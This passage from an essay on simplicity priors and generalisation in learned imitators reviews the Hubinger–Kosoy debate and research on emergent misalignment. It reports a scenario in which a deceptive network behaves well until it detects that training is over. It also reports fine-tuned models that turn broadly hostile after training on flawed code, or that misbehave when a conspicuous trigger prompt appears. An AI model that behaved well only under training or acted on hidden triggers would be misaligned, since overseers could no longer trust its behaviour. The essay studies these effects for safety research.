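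For the three target functions examined closely, the strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the true one, as we would expect from a learner that drops exceptions its training data don't show, such as the untested exception for legal threats. But the unseen inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs, so the experiments don't test the kind of novelty that matters most for an imitator. The paper also suggests that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases that the training method adds, which sampling random parameters can't reveal.

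### Sterkenburg's reply

Mingard and colleagues suggest that their results may have fruitful links to the optimality of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg, responding to their paper, is sceptical. He finds the measured bias interesting but objects to treating it as a stand-in for the universal simplicity prior, because Lempel-Ziv compression is only one of many computable ways to measure description length.

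The measures can differ greatly. A short program can print a million binary digits of pi, but a compressor that looks for repeated patterns can barely shorten them. A network whose simplicity bias matches the compressor's measure would treat the digits as noise.

Sterkenburg has the same complaint about work that treats Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal for machine learning. An example is the 2024 work of Grau-Moya and colleagues, who credit Solomonoff with having "arguably solved the century-old induction problem" and approximate the predictor by limiting its computation. Sterkenburg advises finding out which assumptions a real learning method makes and what kinds of data they suit.

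The measurements show that small networks are biased toward regular functions over irregular ones. But we can't use them to determine whether a language model needs 3 bits or 30 to represent "forward legal threats", and the theory's predictions about how the model will respond to its first legal threat depend on that number.

### One trained network in place of a mixture

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error on some examples and produces a single network. Evan Hubinger raised this as an objection to the deferring imitator in a 2021 exchange with Kosoy. If gradient descent roughly finds the most probable model under a simplicity prior, it resembles MAP prediction, whose error bounds are exponentially worse than the mixture's. A single network also provides no set of plausible hypotheses whose disagreement could trigger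 a question. Hubinger expected developers to keep preferring methods like gradient descent because the computing power needed for true Bayesian updating would always achieve more if used for other methods.

Kosoy replied that there is no sharp line between the two. Kosoy argued that any effective learning method must approximate Bayesian performance, meaning it learns from a reasonable amount of data whenever the truth has a reasonable weight under some rich prior. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but said it might still lack useful properties such as error bounds.

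Experiments by Mingard and colleagues give Kosoy some support. They used Bayes' rule to predict the distribution of complexity among learned functions, then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points. The predicted and observed distributions agreed well. They also cite a 2021 study that found the same rough agreement for many datasets and architectures. This evidence suggests that a trained network is more like a random draw from the posterior than the single most probable hypothesis.

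A network drawn once at random from the posterior behaves differently from both a mixture and MAP prediction. With the earlier 10-bit deviation on French messages, a mixture that samples anew for each message has a 62% chance of forwarding at least one in a thousand. The single network has about a 0.1% chance of containing the deviation, but if it does, it forwards all thousand. The average number of forwarded messages is the same in both cases. MAP prediction would never forward a message, but it would also never follow a true exception that started with less weight than the plain rule.

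The agreement that Mingard and colleagues found is too coarse to settle what happens with rare deviations. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 4,097 would appear in a set of a thousand training runs only about a quarter of the time. A commenter on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* doubts the comparison altogether, arguing that gradient descent learns by local steps, so it is "basically a completely different learning algorithm" from Bayesian updating.

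One clear case is learning parity, which *Proof idea* mentions as something Bayesian learning can do and gradient descent can't. Suppose 100 switches control a light, which is on when an odd number of switches in some secret group are on. The group takes only 100 bits to describe, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so a Bayesian learner needs little more than 100 examples. But every wrong group predicts the light correctly exactly half the time, even if it differs from the right one by a single switch, so gradient descent gets no signal that it is close.

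Kosoy also suggested ways to recover the deferring imitator's caution, such as training several networks from different starting points and treating them as the top set. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, larger ones probably even more so. Networks trained this way might rarely disagree enough to trigger a question.

Kosoy's other suggestion was to train a network to abstain. It would practise on artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior and score zero whenever it made no prediction. With one choice of constants, a prediction would score

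1 − 0.9 × (largest value of (p + 0.01)/(q + 0.01) over the possible outcomes),

where p is the predicted probability of an outcome and q is the true one. A perfect prediction scores 0.1. A prediction that gives 50% to something that can't happen scores about −45, so the network should abstain when in doubt. Kosoy presented the formula as a rough idea that probably needed changes.

Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could score well until some clue, such as the date in a text from the internet, showed that training was over. Kosoy answered that the artificial worlds contain no such clues, and that if the real world is a typical draw from the same prior, the network can't tell the difference. Testing it in n worlds would then make its chance of failure roughly proportional to 1/n. Hubinger thought no competitive system could remain unable to tell. Kosoy took this as a doubt about realizability,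 which the original theorems also need, rather than a problem specific to neural networks. That reply is logically fair, but it doesn't solve the practical problem that a competitive network might recognize when training is over.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models provide direct evidence of what imitators do outside their training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers to some of them. Prompts that resembled the training data drew more of these answers.

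According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained on about 6,000 examples of flawed code went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes. A control presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code itself can't have been the whole cause.

In the theory's terms, questions about subjects other than code are unprecedented events. The training examples fit the rules "write harmful code and otherwise behave as before" and "be harmful" equally well. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models learn the broad rule. Experts surveyed before the effect was widely known failed to predict it.

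An earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, shows that models can learn the narrow rule. Turner and Soligo trained models to give bad medical advice and added a KL penalty for changing their behaviour in other domains. The models then gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The penalty provided evidence about other subjects, which the medical examples lacked. Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions and found that the general one was more stable and more efficient.

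Training can also make the misbehaviour narrow by pairing the bad examples with a distinctive cue. In *Flamingos (among other things) reduce emergent misalignment*, the bad examples came with strange system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). The resulting models misbehaved on subjects like those in the training data or whenever the strange prompt was present, but much less elsewhere. Networks can therefore learn a rule with a trigger quite readily if the trigger is conspicuous in the data.

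### Whether simplicity explains the results

The recipe for deviating hypotheses suggests that the narrow rule takes longer to describe, because it has to specify both the bad behaviour and the subjects where it occurs, while the broad rule can leave out the subjects. A preference for short descriptions would then favour broad misbehaviour for the same reason it usually favours "always answers" over a rule with an exception. A reader of *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* made the similar point that a conditional policy has to link its output to its input, whereas a change of personality applies everywhere.

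The stability measurement fits this explanation. A solution that tolerates small changes to its parameters tends to fill more of parameter space, which in Bushnaq's bound means a shorter description. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) add some indirect support. They varied the learning schedule to look for a different solution that fitted the narrow data as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

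But simplicity may not be the only reason models learn the broad solution. A reader of *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* was surprised that the broad solution also seemed to perform better on the medical task, and another comment offered a reason. A narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and its loss is huge whenever it misses one. If it misses 1% of them and then gives the training answer a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the loss over 6,000 examples adds up to about 600 bits, which would outweigh any plausible difference in description length. If this comment is right, the broad rule also fits the training data better, unlike in the help-desk examples.

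Other explanations start from what the model learned before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that are shared across four unrelated kinds of bad training data. When the researchers removed activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never had the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing the same directions from the parameter updates made almost no difference.

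This is strong evidence that the component matters, and it is compatible with a simplicity prior. A model that already represents a malicious character can switch to it with a small change, just as a program that already distinguishes languages needs few extra bits to single out French. The same study found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment, which a description-length account also predicts. If each narrow rule takes 12 bits and the malicious character takes 20, the narrow rule is shorter for one domain, but the character is shorter for four domains, where the narrow rules take 48 bits in total.

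Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted its alignment scores on them afterwards. So the relevant prior for a fine-tuned model seems to depend heavily on its earlier training. Measurements on networks with random parameters are of little use for estimating it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the internal structures that earlier safety training built. The simplest version of this idea doesn't easily explain the security-course control, where training on the same code did much less damage when the context made it innocent. Erosion could still account for part of the effect.

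The failure of the expert survey is a reason not to accept the simplicity explanation too easily, because once we know that a model has learned the broad rule, we can always call that rule simple. To test the theory, someone has to measure how simple the two descriptions are first and then predict which one training will find. The work on stability and efficiency is a start, but it compares solutions that researchers had already found.

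The effect may also be less robust than the early results suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended on minor features of the training data. The models seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples, but this was mostly due to differences in response length. Once the researchers made the lengths equal, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The study found little evidence of a stable internal sign that misalignment was about to appear.

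*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. It tries to address this by tracking eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and pairing each harmful training set with a harmless one. According to the paper, researchers still disagree about why misbehaviour generalises so broadly, partly because differences in training set-ups prevent them from testing the rival explanations against one another.
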